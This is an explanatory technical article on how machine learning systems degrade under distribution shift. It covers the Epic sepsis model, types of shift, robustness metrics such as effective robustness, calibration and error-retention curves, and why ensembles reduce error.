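# Robust and fragile learned systems under distribution shift: do ensembles, modular designs and hybrids degrade more gently than single models?

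## Distribution shift and the kinds of system compared

Engineers train a machine learning system on a set of examples and usually test it on others held back from the same source. In use, the cases often come from a different source, for example when a hospital buys a new type of scanner or an epidemic changes its mix of patients. Computer scientists call this difference between the training data and the data in use distribution shift, and it usually lowers accuracy. How much accuracy falls, and whether anyone notices, may depend on the system's design. Some engineers average several models in an ensemble. Others build a modular system from separate parts, or a hybrid that ties learned parts to explicit rules or physical equations. Still others think that a single, better-trained model does as well.

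The Epic Sepsis Model, installed in hundreds of US hospitals, shows the problem in practice. It scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Such scores are commonly judged by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gets an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. Epic, the model's developer, reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found 0.65.

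Part of that gap may come from Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis. One researcher on the validation study called that definition imprecise, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The setting mattered too, since the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

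COVID-19 then changed the patient population. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the three weeks before each health system's first case with the three weeks after. Patient numbers fell by 35% and daily alerts rose by 43%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained of too many. The study did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version, still with large differences between institutions.

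### What can shift

Write x for an input, such as a patient's record, and y for its label, such as "sepsis" or "no sepsis". The training data come from a joint distribution P_train(x, y) and the data in use from P_deploy(x, y). Distribution shift means that the two differ. A joint distribution factors in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y),

and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) derives the three textbook kinds of shift by asking which factor changes. A fourth kind matters a good deal for comparing designs.

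- Changed inputs (covariate shift): P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that trained on daytime images and runs at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian.
- Changed class frequencies (label shift): P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. In the example of *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025), prevention lowers the rate of an infection, while people who do catch it show the same signs as before.
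- Changed input-label relation (concept shift): P(y | x) itself changes. A traffic-light controller may count the same number of cars in each lane as it did in training, and yet the traffic develops quite differently over the next few minutes, as *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) points out.
- New combinations of familiar parts: each part occurs in the training data, and the combination does not. Sagel, Sahu and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge as Invariance*, retell a well-known example in which most training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. A network can separate the two by the colour of the ground, and a cow on a beach then comes out as a camel.

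A change in class frequencies can make a network's predicted probabilities wrong even when individual cases look the same. Suppose half the patients in the training data had an infection, and the network gives a new patient an 80% chance of having it, which is odds of 4:1. If prevention then cuts the infection rate to 10%, the prior odds fall from 1:1 to 1:9. By Bayes' rule, the right odds for an identical patient are now 4:9, a probability of about 31%, but the network still predicts 80%.

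Real shifts tend to combine more than one kind. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital for a simulated screening task. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, and a neural network could identify which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set, but that cue doesn't help on the Indiana images.

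To check this explanation, the team built training sets that differed only in how much pneumonia rates varied between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score at the training hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The team could not rule out other differences between the hospitals, but the experiment shows how a better test score can come from a pattern that does not hold elsewhere. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) gives a formal treatment of one family of mixed shifts, those in which a change in class frequencies and a change in inputs occur one after the other.

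### Four ways to add two digits

The designs are easier to compare on a small task in which a system takes two images of handwritten digits and outputs their sum. There are 100 ordered pairs of digits and 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18.

A monolithic model is one network trained end to end, with no imposed division into parts. It takes both images at once and returns a probability for each of the 19 possible sums. It is trained on pairs of images labelled with the correct sum, and its design does not separate reading the digits from adding them.

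An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually by averaging or voting. An engineer might train the network above five times, from different random starting points, and average the five sets of probabilities. This is a deep ensemble, in which the copies share an architecture and training data and differ only in their random start. In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) build one the same way, from five networks that each mark multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. Disagreement among the five also gives a measure of uncertainty.

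A modular architecture divides the network into parts meant to do different jobs, with a rule that determines which parts process each input. In a system that adds the digits shown in two images, for example, one module reads each image in turn and a second learned module adds the results. If some inputs contained a minus sign, the rule could send those to a third module that subtracts. In a mixture of experts, the rule is learned. A router sends each input, or each token of text, to a few of many subnetworks, and training determines what each subnetwork does.

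A hybrid system joins learned components to explicit rules, programs or physical equations. Here a network reads each image and returns ten probabilities, one per digit, and ordinary arithmetic does the rest:

P(sum = s) = Σ P₁(a) P₂(s − a), summed over the digits a for which s − a is also a digit.

The probability of a sum of 3, for instance, is the total of the probabilities of the pairs 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, and 3 and 0. The idea of combining symbolic programs and neural networks is old. Sagel and colleagues describe early systems as a loop in which a symbolic program supplied partial expert knowledge to a neural network, the network trained, and the program extracted whatever rules it could from the trained network.

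Suppose the training data never put a 7 next to an 8. Neither the monolithic model nor any of the five models in the ensemble has been trained on that pair. The modular system copes if its adder has learned addition in general rather than memorised pairs. The hybrid needs no example of the pair, provided its reader can recognise a 7 and an 8 separately. But if people start writing with a thick marker, the hybrid's exact arithmetic doesn't help, because its reader fails.

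These designs can overlap. Averaging five hybrids produces an ensemble, and engineers commonly train a mixture of experts, which is modular, end to end like a single model.

### From broken parts to unfamiliar data

"Graceful degradation" originally meant that when parts of a system stop working, the system should lose performance in the most efficient way possible. Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, cites a 1991 paper by Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing for this older sense.

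Expert systems of the 1980s, programs made of hand-written if-then rules, could do well on the cases their rules covered and fail abruptly just outside them. Critics called this brittleness. Neural-network researchers of the same decade, including David Rumelhart and James McClelland, argued that their networks would fail more gently. They reasoned that a network spreads what it has learned over many connections, so removing some of its units degrades the output slightly without erasing any single fact.

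That argument is about damage, though, and expert systems failed on unfamiliar questions even when all their rules were intact. Deleting a tenth of a network's units doesn't change its inputs, so tolerating that loss is no evidence that the network will tolerate unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs taken at night, when all its units are intact.

Dymond proposes defining graceful degradation in machine learning as optimising the drop in a model's performance as the data move further from its training distribution. He worries less about the errors themselves than about how often networks make them with high confidence. One of his examples is a drone that surveys a coast after a tsunami. If the scene is unfamiliar, the drone could alert the operator that its classification is uncertain, or fall back on a coarser label, such as flooded land of unknown type. He would also count asking for new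 labels and retraining as graceful degradation.

A graceful loss of performance is gradual and preferably also detectable, rather than sudden or silent. A system can have one of these properties without the other. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, built a sepsis model that marks unfamiliar patients as indeterminate and gives them no risk score. The model is no use as a predictor for those patients, but staff can see that it isn't.

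### Why no design withstands every shift

There are eight possible three-bit inputs. If each has a label of 0 or 1 and the training data cover six of them, the other two can be labelled in four ways (00, 01, 10 and 11). Whatever a system predicts for these two inputs, it gets both right in one of the four cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in one. Averaged over the four cases, it gets half right, the same as random guessing, whether it is an ensemble, a hybrid or a single model. David Wolpert proved general results of this kind in the 1990s, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

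Chen and Xia (2026) make a related argument in probabilistic terms in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. The training distribution does not determine the labels of inputs outside the region it covers, so an average over those labels can take any value. Malinin and colleagues conclude from no-free-lunch that, since no model can be robust to all shifts, a model's estimated uncertainty should be high where it fails.

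The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it averages over every conceivable labelling equally, and in practice some labellings are much more likely than others. A 7 written in thick ink, for example, is still a 7. A design can therefore do better on the shifts that actually occur if its built-in assumptions fit them, though it will do worse on shifts that they don't fit. A classifier that blanks out the background of a photograph will still recognise a cow on a beach, as long as the background is the main thing that changes.

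A bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gives the limit in terms that one can partly measure. Call the training distribution the source S and the distribution in use the target T, and let h be any classifier from a class H that sorts inputs into two categories. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The left side is the target error, the share of inputs that h gets wrong in use. On the right, ε_S(h) is the source error, which ordinary testing estimates.

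The distance d(S, T) depends on the class H. Take two classifiers from H and note how often they disagree on source inputs and how often on target inputs; d is twice the largest gap that any such pair can produce. It needs no labels. In practice one can approximate a distance of this sort by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs: the more easily it separates them, the further apart they are. (A version of the bound for finite samples adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow.)

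The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint predictor, the classifier in H for which that sum is lowest. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' email and then given to a new user. The new user's mail is different, so d is above zero, but λ is small if people broadly agree on what counts as spam. If some users want newsletters that others consider spam, no single filter suits both groups, λ is large, and a low source error does not guarantee a low target error.

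To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint predictor. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. This rate differs between source and target by at most ½ d. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. With a source error of 5%, a ½ d of 10 points and a λ of 4 points, the target error is at most 19%.

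That figure is an upper bound, and the actual error may be far lower. Computing λ also requires labels from the target, which are usually missing. Some related bounds replace λ with a direct measure of how much the labelling has changed, but Chen and Xia show that this measure is ill-defined when target inputs fall outside the region that training covered. They instead match source points with target points, mostly nearby ones, and compare the labels within each match. This method assumes that the model's output changes smoothly with its input.

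The choice of design affects the bound's terms, although the bound does not refer to architecture explicitly. Imposing modules or rules narrows the class H. The distance can then only shrink or stay the same, because fewer pairs of classifiers remain to disagree, while λ can only grow or stay the same, because the restriction may exclude the best joint predictor. A larger and more flexible network has the opposite effect on both terms, so people who disagree about design are in effect disagreeing about which term will matter more.

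Malinin and colleagues average many models because the method suits almost any task, needs no advance knowledge of the shift and yields an estimate of uncertainty, though it requires computing power and memory for every model. Advocates of modular designs expect modules that learned separate tasks to keep working in new combinations. Those who add explicit rules rely on rules, such as those of arithmetic, that stay true when conditions change, but the learned perception that supplies their inputs may not stay accurate. A fourth group would put the same effort into improving a single model with more varied data and better training, so that fewer inputs are unfamiliar.

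## How robustness is measured

Which of these groups appears to be right depends partly on the measure. For example, AlexNet (2012) and ResNet-50 (2015) are image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) lists their accuracy on ordinary test photographs and their average accuracy on copies distorted by effects such as noise, blur and artificial fog. AlexNet falls from 56.5% to 21.6%, and ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 41.6%. Using these figures, three simple measures of robustness each give a different comparison of the two classifiers.

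- Accuracy under shift is the share of shifted inputs that a system gets right. ResNet-50 is almost twice as good.
- Absolute drop is in-distribution accuracy minus accuracy under shift. The two networks are about level, at 35.0 and 34.5 points.
- Relative drop is the absolute drop divided by in-distribution accuracy. AlexNet loses 62% of its accuracy and ResNet-50 loses 45%.

Someone who has to run one of these networks on bad photographs should care about accuracy under shift. The drops in accuracy measure how far an ordinary test score still holds once conditions change. A useless system does well on them, because a classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy when its inputs change.

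### Error as a shift gets worse

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test images at five severities each. Write E(s, c) for a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s. Its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), with both sums over the five severities,

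and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions. Some corruptions are much harder than others, which is why the formula divides by a baseline network's error, as *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) explains. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images:

Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)].

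The two versions can give very different results. On Taori and colleagues' averages, ResNet-50 makes 74% as many errors as AlexNet on distorted images, but its error rises 99% as much as AlexNet's. An early version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), took the relative score as a sign that robustness in itself had declined from AlexNet to ResNet. In the later version, Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the change as negligible. Researchers have also prepared the corrupted images in slightly different ways, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes, so scores from different papers are not strictly comparable.

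An average over severities doesn't show whether error rises gradually. Suppose one network's error at the five severities is 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50%, and another's is 20, 20, 20, 70 and 70%. Both average 40%. The slope of a straight line fitted to error against severity distinguishes them, at 5 points per step for the first network and 15 for the second. But the slope doesn't show that the second network's error stays at 20% up to severity 3 and then jumps to 70%. Assessing graceful degradation therefore requires looking at the whole curve. Slopes from different benchmarks also aren't comparable, because each benchmark's designers pick their own severity levels.

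### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues wanted to separate robustness from plain accuracy. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on shifted images, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted images, but it started 10 points ahead. They propose comparing each model's accuracy on shifted images with what is normal for models with the same accuracy on the original images.

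1. Collect many standard models and measure the in-distribution accuracy x and out-of-distribution accuracy y of each. Taori and colleagues used 78 networks trained on ImageNet alone, without any technique meant to improve robustness.
2. Convert both accuracies to logits, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of being right. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and in their data it gave the best straight-line fits.
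3. Fit the line logit(y) = a + b · logit(x) and convert it back to accuracies. Call the result β(x), the out-of-distribution accuracy one would expect from a standard model with in-distribution accuracy x.
4. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above that expectation, ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f)).

Some researchers replace the logit with the probit, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which has a similar shape. The method depends on the standard models lying close to a line, and how close they lie varies with the shift. The share of variation the line explains (r²) was 1.00, after rounding, on a re-collected version of ImageNet's test set, 0.95 on photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints, and 0.83 on one set of video frames.

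As an invented example, suppose the shift halves the odds of a correct answer for every standard model, so that logit(y) = logit(x) − ln 2. A standard model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4:1, which fall to 2:1, or 67%. One with 95% accuracy has odds of 19:1, which fall to 9.5:1, or about 90%. The first loses 13 points and the second fewer than 5, although neither has any special robustness.

| System | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Drop (points) | Accuracy expected from the line | Effective robustness (points) |
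|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 10 | 81.8% | −1.8 |
| B | 85% | 78% | 7 | 73.9% | +4.1 |
| C | 75% | 67% | 8 | 60.0% | +7.0 |

System A has the highest accuracy under shift, B the smallest drop and C the highest effective robustness. A hospital choosing among them now should install A, because C gets 13 more cases in every 100 wrong, even though A does slightly worse under shift than is typical for a model with its accuracy on unshifted data. C's design is worth a researcher's attention only if a more accurate version keeps the 7-point excess, which can't be determined from the table.

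Taori and colleagues saw this risk and added a second quantity, relative robustness, which is the change an intervention makes to a given model's accuracy under shift. Relative robustness can be negative even when effective robustness is positive. They tested networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. On the worst frame from each of a set of short video clips, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than a ResNet-50 without the special training. Taori and colleagues call an intervention useful only if it improves both quantities.

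Effective robustness also depends on how a paper defines it and which models it uses to fit the line. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the term for the ratio of out-of-distribution to in-distribution accuracy, which is one minus the relative drop. This ratio ranks models in the same order as the distance from the line when their in-distribution accuracy is equal, but can rank them differently when it isn't. In the table above, the ratio puts B first (0.92), while the distance from the line puts C first. The paper used the distance from the line only as a check, because its 24 models ranged from 82.5% to 89.3% in-distribution, too narrow a range to fit a line reliably. If averaging makes an ensemble more accurate in-distribution than every model used to fit the line, its expected out-of-distribution accuracy is an extrapolation.

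### Groups and confidence

An average over a test set can hide a group on which a system fails. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any predefined group. If a network gets 98% right on a group that makes up 95% of the test set and 40% right on the rest, its overall accuracy is 95% and its worst-group accuracy is 40%. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of this kind based on CelebA, a set of portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair. Most of the blond people in the training data are women, so networks learn to use sex as a cue and have the most trouble with blond men. The test set contains only 180 images of blond men, so an accuracy of 50% on them has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and small differences in worst-group accuracy are weak evidence that one design is better than another.

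Accuracy also ignores confidence, which matters for whether a failure is detectable. A system is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives an 80% probability, about 80% turn out as predicted. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in bin b) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|.

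A change in accuracy doesn't determine what happens to calibration. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove this for language models that judge another model's answers by estimating the probability that each is correct. Suppose that in a new subject a judge rates half the answers 25% likely to be correct and the other half 75%. If those probabilities are right, its calibration error is zero. If instead the answers rated 25% are correct 75% of the time and vice versa, the error is 50 points. Half of all answers are correct in both cases, so the accuracy gap between the old subject and the new one is the same.

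Calibration alone is not enough, however. If half of all patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated and useless. The Brier score deals with this by averaging the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0:

Brier = average of (q − y)².

A lower Brier score is better. If an event happens half the time, a model that always gives it a 50% chance is well calibrated but useless, and it scores 0.25. A model that gives 90% or 10%, and is right nine times in ten, is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09. Afrin and Shihab rely mainly on the Brier score and on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. They treat binned calibration error as secondary because it depends on the choice of bins.

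One can also extend effective robustness to these measures. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) plot in-distribution against out-of-distribution values of the Brier score, log loss and a squared form of calibration error. For ordinary ECE, they found little correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution values, so there is no expected out-of-distribution value to compare a model with. A low ECE on the usual test set is also poor evidence of a low ECE elsewhere.

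The error-retention curve combines accuracy and uncertainty. To draw it, evaluators rank all predictions from most to least uncertain, replace them with the correct answers in that order, and plot the remaining error against the share of predictions kept. This imitates a system that passes the cases it is least sure of to a human who is always right. Suppose that, on five cases each, system D gets only its two most uncertain predictions wrong, while system E gets only its most certain prediction wrong.

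| Predictions kept | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining error, D | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Remaining error, E | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Each step is 0.2 wide. If straight lines join the points, the area under D's curve is 0.2 × (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.08, and the area under E's is 0.2 × (4 × 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.18. A smaller area is better, so D scores better than E even though it makes twice as many errors. If the order of replacement were random, the curves would on average be straight lines with areas of 0.20 for D and 0.10 for E, and E would score better.

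Malinin and colleagues use this area as their main joint measure in the Shifts benchmark. The reversal does occur in practice. On brain scans from a new hospital, one type of ensemble was less accurate than a comparable single network but had the smaller area. However, the area covers every possible division of work between model and human, including those in which the human answers nearly everything. For a clinic that can review only 5% of cases, the curve's height at 95% retention is a more useful measure.

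### What different test sets can show

The most direct test of robustness is to collect a new version of a familiar test set. ImageNetV2 follows the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible, and people do about equally well on both versions. If a network's accuracy drops on the new version, the cause is therefore unlikely to be that the images are harder for everyone. Researchers can't tell from such a set which small difference in collection caused the drop.

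With synthetic corruptions, by contrast, an experimenter knows exactly what changed and by how much, and can produce as many examples as needed. Newer sets are also more realistic. ImageNet-3DCC, for instance, uses the three-dimensional geometry of a scene to place its fog and blur. Models tested on the original ImageNet-C must not be trained on its 75 combinations of corruption and severity. But success on corruptions may not carry over to other shifts. A ResNet-50 trained with two methods of altering training images, DeepAugment and AugMix, gets 58% on Taori and colleagues' distorted images, against 42% for the ordinary version. On ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is −0.1 points, against −0.8 for the ordinary version. Over all the non-standard models in their study, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. Gains can transfer, though,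 since the same two methods gave 11 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions.

Some test sets contain only inputs that an earlier model got wrong. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and networks less accurate than ResNet-50 do little better on it than chance. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least 8 on ImageNet-A. Such a set is a poor way to compare designs, because a system that resembles the filtering model starts at a disadvantage, and an ensemble of ResNet-50s would be an extreme case of this.

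Tests on data from new places come closest to real use. WILDS collects ten such datasets, including wildlife photographs from new camera locations and tissue slides from new hospitals. Many things change at once between places, so these tests can measure a drop in performance but can't show what caused it. The results also depend on which place is held out. When Malinin and colleagues held out one site at a time from their brain-scan data, networks scored higher at an unseen site in Bordeaux than on test scans from their training sites, but far lower at an unseen site in Ljubljana. The researchers chose Ljubljana for the public shifted set because scores fell most there, so this demanding test doesn't estimate how networks would perform at a typical new hospital.

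Shifts divides its data into a training set, "matched" sets from the same conditions, and two shifted sets, one for development and one for the final evaluation. The two shifted sets differ from each other, so a team that tunes its system on the first has not seen the conditions of the second. The final evaluation mixes matched and shifted cases, which is sensible because a system may handle some shifted cases well and some rare familiar ones badly, and its uncertainty estimates should be accurate for both. WILDS, by contrast, assumes that each input is labeled with its source, such as the hospital, but in practice this label may be missing.

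Researchers test a system on new combinations by holding out some pairings of familiar parts, such as 10 of the 100 pairs in the digit-adding task, while keeping every digit in the training data. Real data seldom allow this. Ships rarely sail fast in severe weather, for example, so a network can learn that pattern instead of the physics, and a test on real voyages won't reveal the mistake. Malinin and colleagues therefore used a physical model of a ship to generate 2.5 million artificial cases that cover common and rare conditions equally. However, their test treats the physical model's output as the truth, which may favour a hybrid built on similar equations.

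Any fixed test set covers only a few of the many possible shifts, and a system can do well on it by luck. Malinin and colleagues therefore trust findings that hold on several tasks more than findings from only one.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose an ensemble of five networks performs better under shift than one of its members. The ensemble has five times the parameters and takes five times as much compute to train and run, and it was probably more accurate on familiar data too. The result shows that averaging is useful, but not that it is a better use of the same resources than a larger single network.

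In-distribution performance is the most important thing to equalise, or at least to adjust for with a fitted line. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both systems had a Brier score of 0.084 on the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, so a difference on shifted images would point to the design. They add that many practitioners may choose between systems based on performance within a fixed budget of parameters and computation.

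A comparison cannot hold everything equal at once. A mixture of experts runs only a few of its subnetworks on each input, so it needs less computation than an ordinary network with the same number of parameters, and has more parameters than one that needs the same computation. For a fair comparison, researchers should state which of the two they matched, and preferably report both. A hybrid with built-in arithmetic has information that other models must learn from examples, and matching the training data does not remove that advantage. The advantage is legitimate if the rules would also be available in use, but the comparison is then between kinds of knowledge as much as between designs.

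Training data need the most care, because whether a test set is "out-of-distribution" depends on what the model was trained on. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so cartoons are a shift for a network trained on it alone, but a network pretrained on a billion web images may already have seen cartoons. Taori and colleagues found effective robustness of up to 29 points on ImageNet-R among models trained on extra data, but only about 2 points on ImageNetV2. They warn that the extra data may have included paintings and cartoons.

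Whether a system saw similar data in training hardly matters to a user, since a system that has seen cartoons does work on cartoons. But it matters a great deal for comparing designs, because a new architecture trained on a larger web crawl will look robust even if the architecture contributes nothing. The cleanest remedy is to train all the designs on the same data. Where that is too expensive, private test data help. Malinin and colleagues keep their brain scans from Lausanne off the public web for privacy reasons and run other teams' models on them, so the scans are very unlikely to end up in a training set.

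### Predicting performance without labels

All of these measures require correct answers for the shifted inputs, which are often unavailable when a system is in use. Several methods estimate performance from the shifted inputs and a model's outputs alone. One of them, average thresholded confidence, uses labelled in-distribution data to find a confidence threshold where the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. The predicted accuracy on new inputs is the share whose confidence is above that threshold. Another method measures how often different models agree on the new inputs, assuming that agreement falls along with accuracy.

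Yu and colleagues tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset they calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance across models, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. They counted a method as effective if this correlation was above 0.7.

| Test set | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods out of 10 |
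|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (synthetic corruptions) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 (re-collected) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| TerraInc (wildlife cameras in new locations) | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays, hardest group only) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods work best on synthetic corruptions, where their inventors had mostly tested them. On the chest X-rays, ranking models by agreement tends to place worse models above better ones. Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence causes such failures. For example, a network that has learned to associate blond hair with women will confidently classify a blond man as not blond, so its confidence can't be used to detect the error. The methods did not fail when the team divided a different dataset into groups without such a misleading cue, which supports this explanation.

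Earlier papers often reported correlations above 0.95, but they compared models of a single architecture. Yu and colleagues mixed architectures, which is harder but necessary for comparing designs. Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't show whether the best model is right 90% of the time or 60%.

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without assumptions about how the labels behave, no procedure that sees only unlabelled data from a new domain can guarantee calibration there. For example, two domains could have inputs that look identical, but answers that are correct 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any single probability a system gives for both would be off by at least 25 points in one of them.

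In experiments with language-model judges, recalibrating on just 16 labelled examples from the new domain did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a correction fitted on the old domain. A formal test for failed calibration, based on the accuracy gap between the two domains, detected only 13% of failures even with 1,024 labels.

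## The case for ensembles

Averaging several models takes several times as much computation as running one. The case for doing so begins with an algebraic result that holds for any input, whether or not it resembles the training data.

### Why averaging reduces error

Suppose several models predict a number whose true value is y. Write f_i for the prediction of model i and f̄ for the average of all the predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that

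(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_i − y)² − average of (f_i − f̄)².

The squared error of an ensemble equals the mean squared error of its members minus the spread of their predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby called this spread "ambiguity", and researchers now call the equation the ambiguity decomposition.

We can prove this by writing each member's error as f_i − y = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − y), squaring both sides and averaging over the members. The cross term is 2(f̄ − y) times the average of f_i − f̄, which is zero because deviations from an average sum to zero. The members' mean squared error therefore equals their spread plus the ensemble's squared error. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same proof for a weighted average.

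Suppose the true temperature is 20 degrees and three networks predict 18, 21 and 27. The ensemble predicts their average, 22. The networks' squared errors are 4, 1 and 49, with a mean of 18. Their squared distances from 22 are 16, 1 and 25, with a mean of 14. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 18 − 14 = 4.

If the networks had instead predicted 25, 26 and 27, the spread would be only 0.67, and the ensemble's squared error would be 36, compared with an average of 36.67 for its members. Averaging removes the part of the error on which members differ and leaves the part they share, so it helps less when their errors are more correlated. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that the equation is equivalent to the older split of error into bias (the error of the average prediction) and variance (the scatter around it).

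*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) points out that the equation also covers the Brier score if the predictions are probabilities and y is 1 or 0. Suppose three models give probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30% to an event that then happens. Their mean Brier score is 0.22, the spread is 0.06, and the averaged forecast of 60% scores 0.16. With more than two classes, the spread is the sum of the spreads for each class. Abe and colleagues note that the log loss of an averaged forecast also can't be higher than the mean log loss of its members.

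Accuracy has no such guarantee. If three models assign probabilities of 55%, 55% and 10% to the right answer in a two-class problem, two of them are right, but the ensemble is wrong because its average probability for that answer is only 40%.

The equation also doesn't imply that an ensemble beats its best member. In the temperature example, the ensemble's squared error is 4, but the network that predicted 21 has a squared error of 1. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a member can be so inaccurate, or so similar to the others, that the best weight to give it is zero. But an engineer has to know which member is best to use it alone. Labelled test data can identify it for familiar inputs, but the ranking may change after a shift, when labels are usually missing. Picking one of the three temperature networks at random would give an expected squared error of 18.

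### Why members should disagree on unfamiliar data

Training constrains a model only where there are data. If the training examples are the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with target values 0, 1 and 2, both the line f(x) = x and the curve g(x) = x + 0.1·x(x − 1)(x − 2) fit them exactly. The two differ by less than 0.04 between 0 and 2, but by 0.6 at x = 3, 6 at x = 5 and 72 at x = 10.

Large networks are far more flexible than these curves. The same training procedure can produce networks that do equally well on familiar data but behave very differently under shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call this underspecification, as Quint explains in *Perturb and Correct* (2026). A single network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is therefore partly an accident of training. An ensemble samples several such networks, and the spread between their predictions shows how much the data left undetermined.

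Krogh and Vedelsby had already concluded from this that if all members fit the training data closely, a large spread means that the input is not close to any training example, because both the errors and the spread are small near those examples. Measuring the spread requires no labels. They trained five small networks to approximate a square wave, a function that jumps between two values, and found a strong though imperfect correlation between spread and error. However, a small spread doesn't show that the input is close to a training example, because members can agree and all be wrong, as in the example with predictions of 25, 26 and 27.

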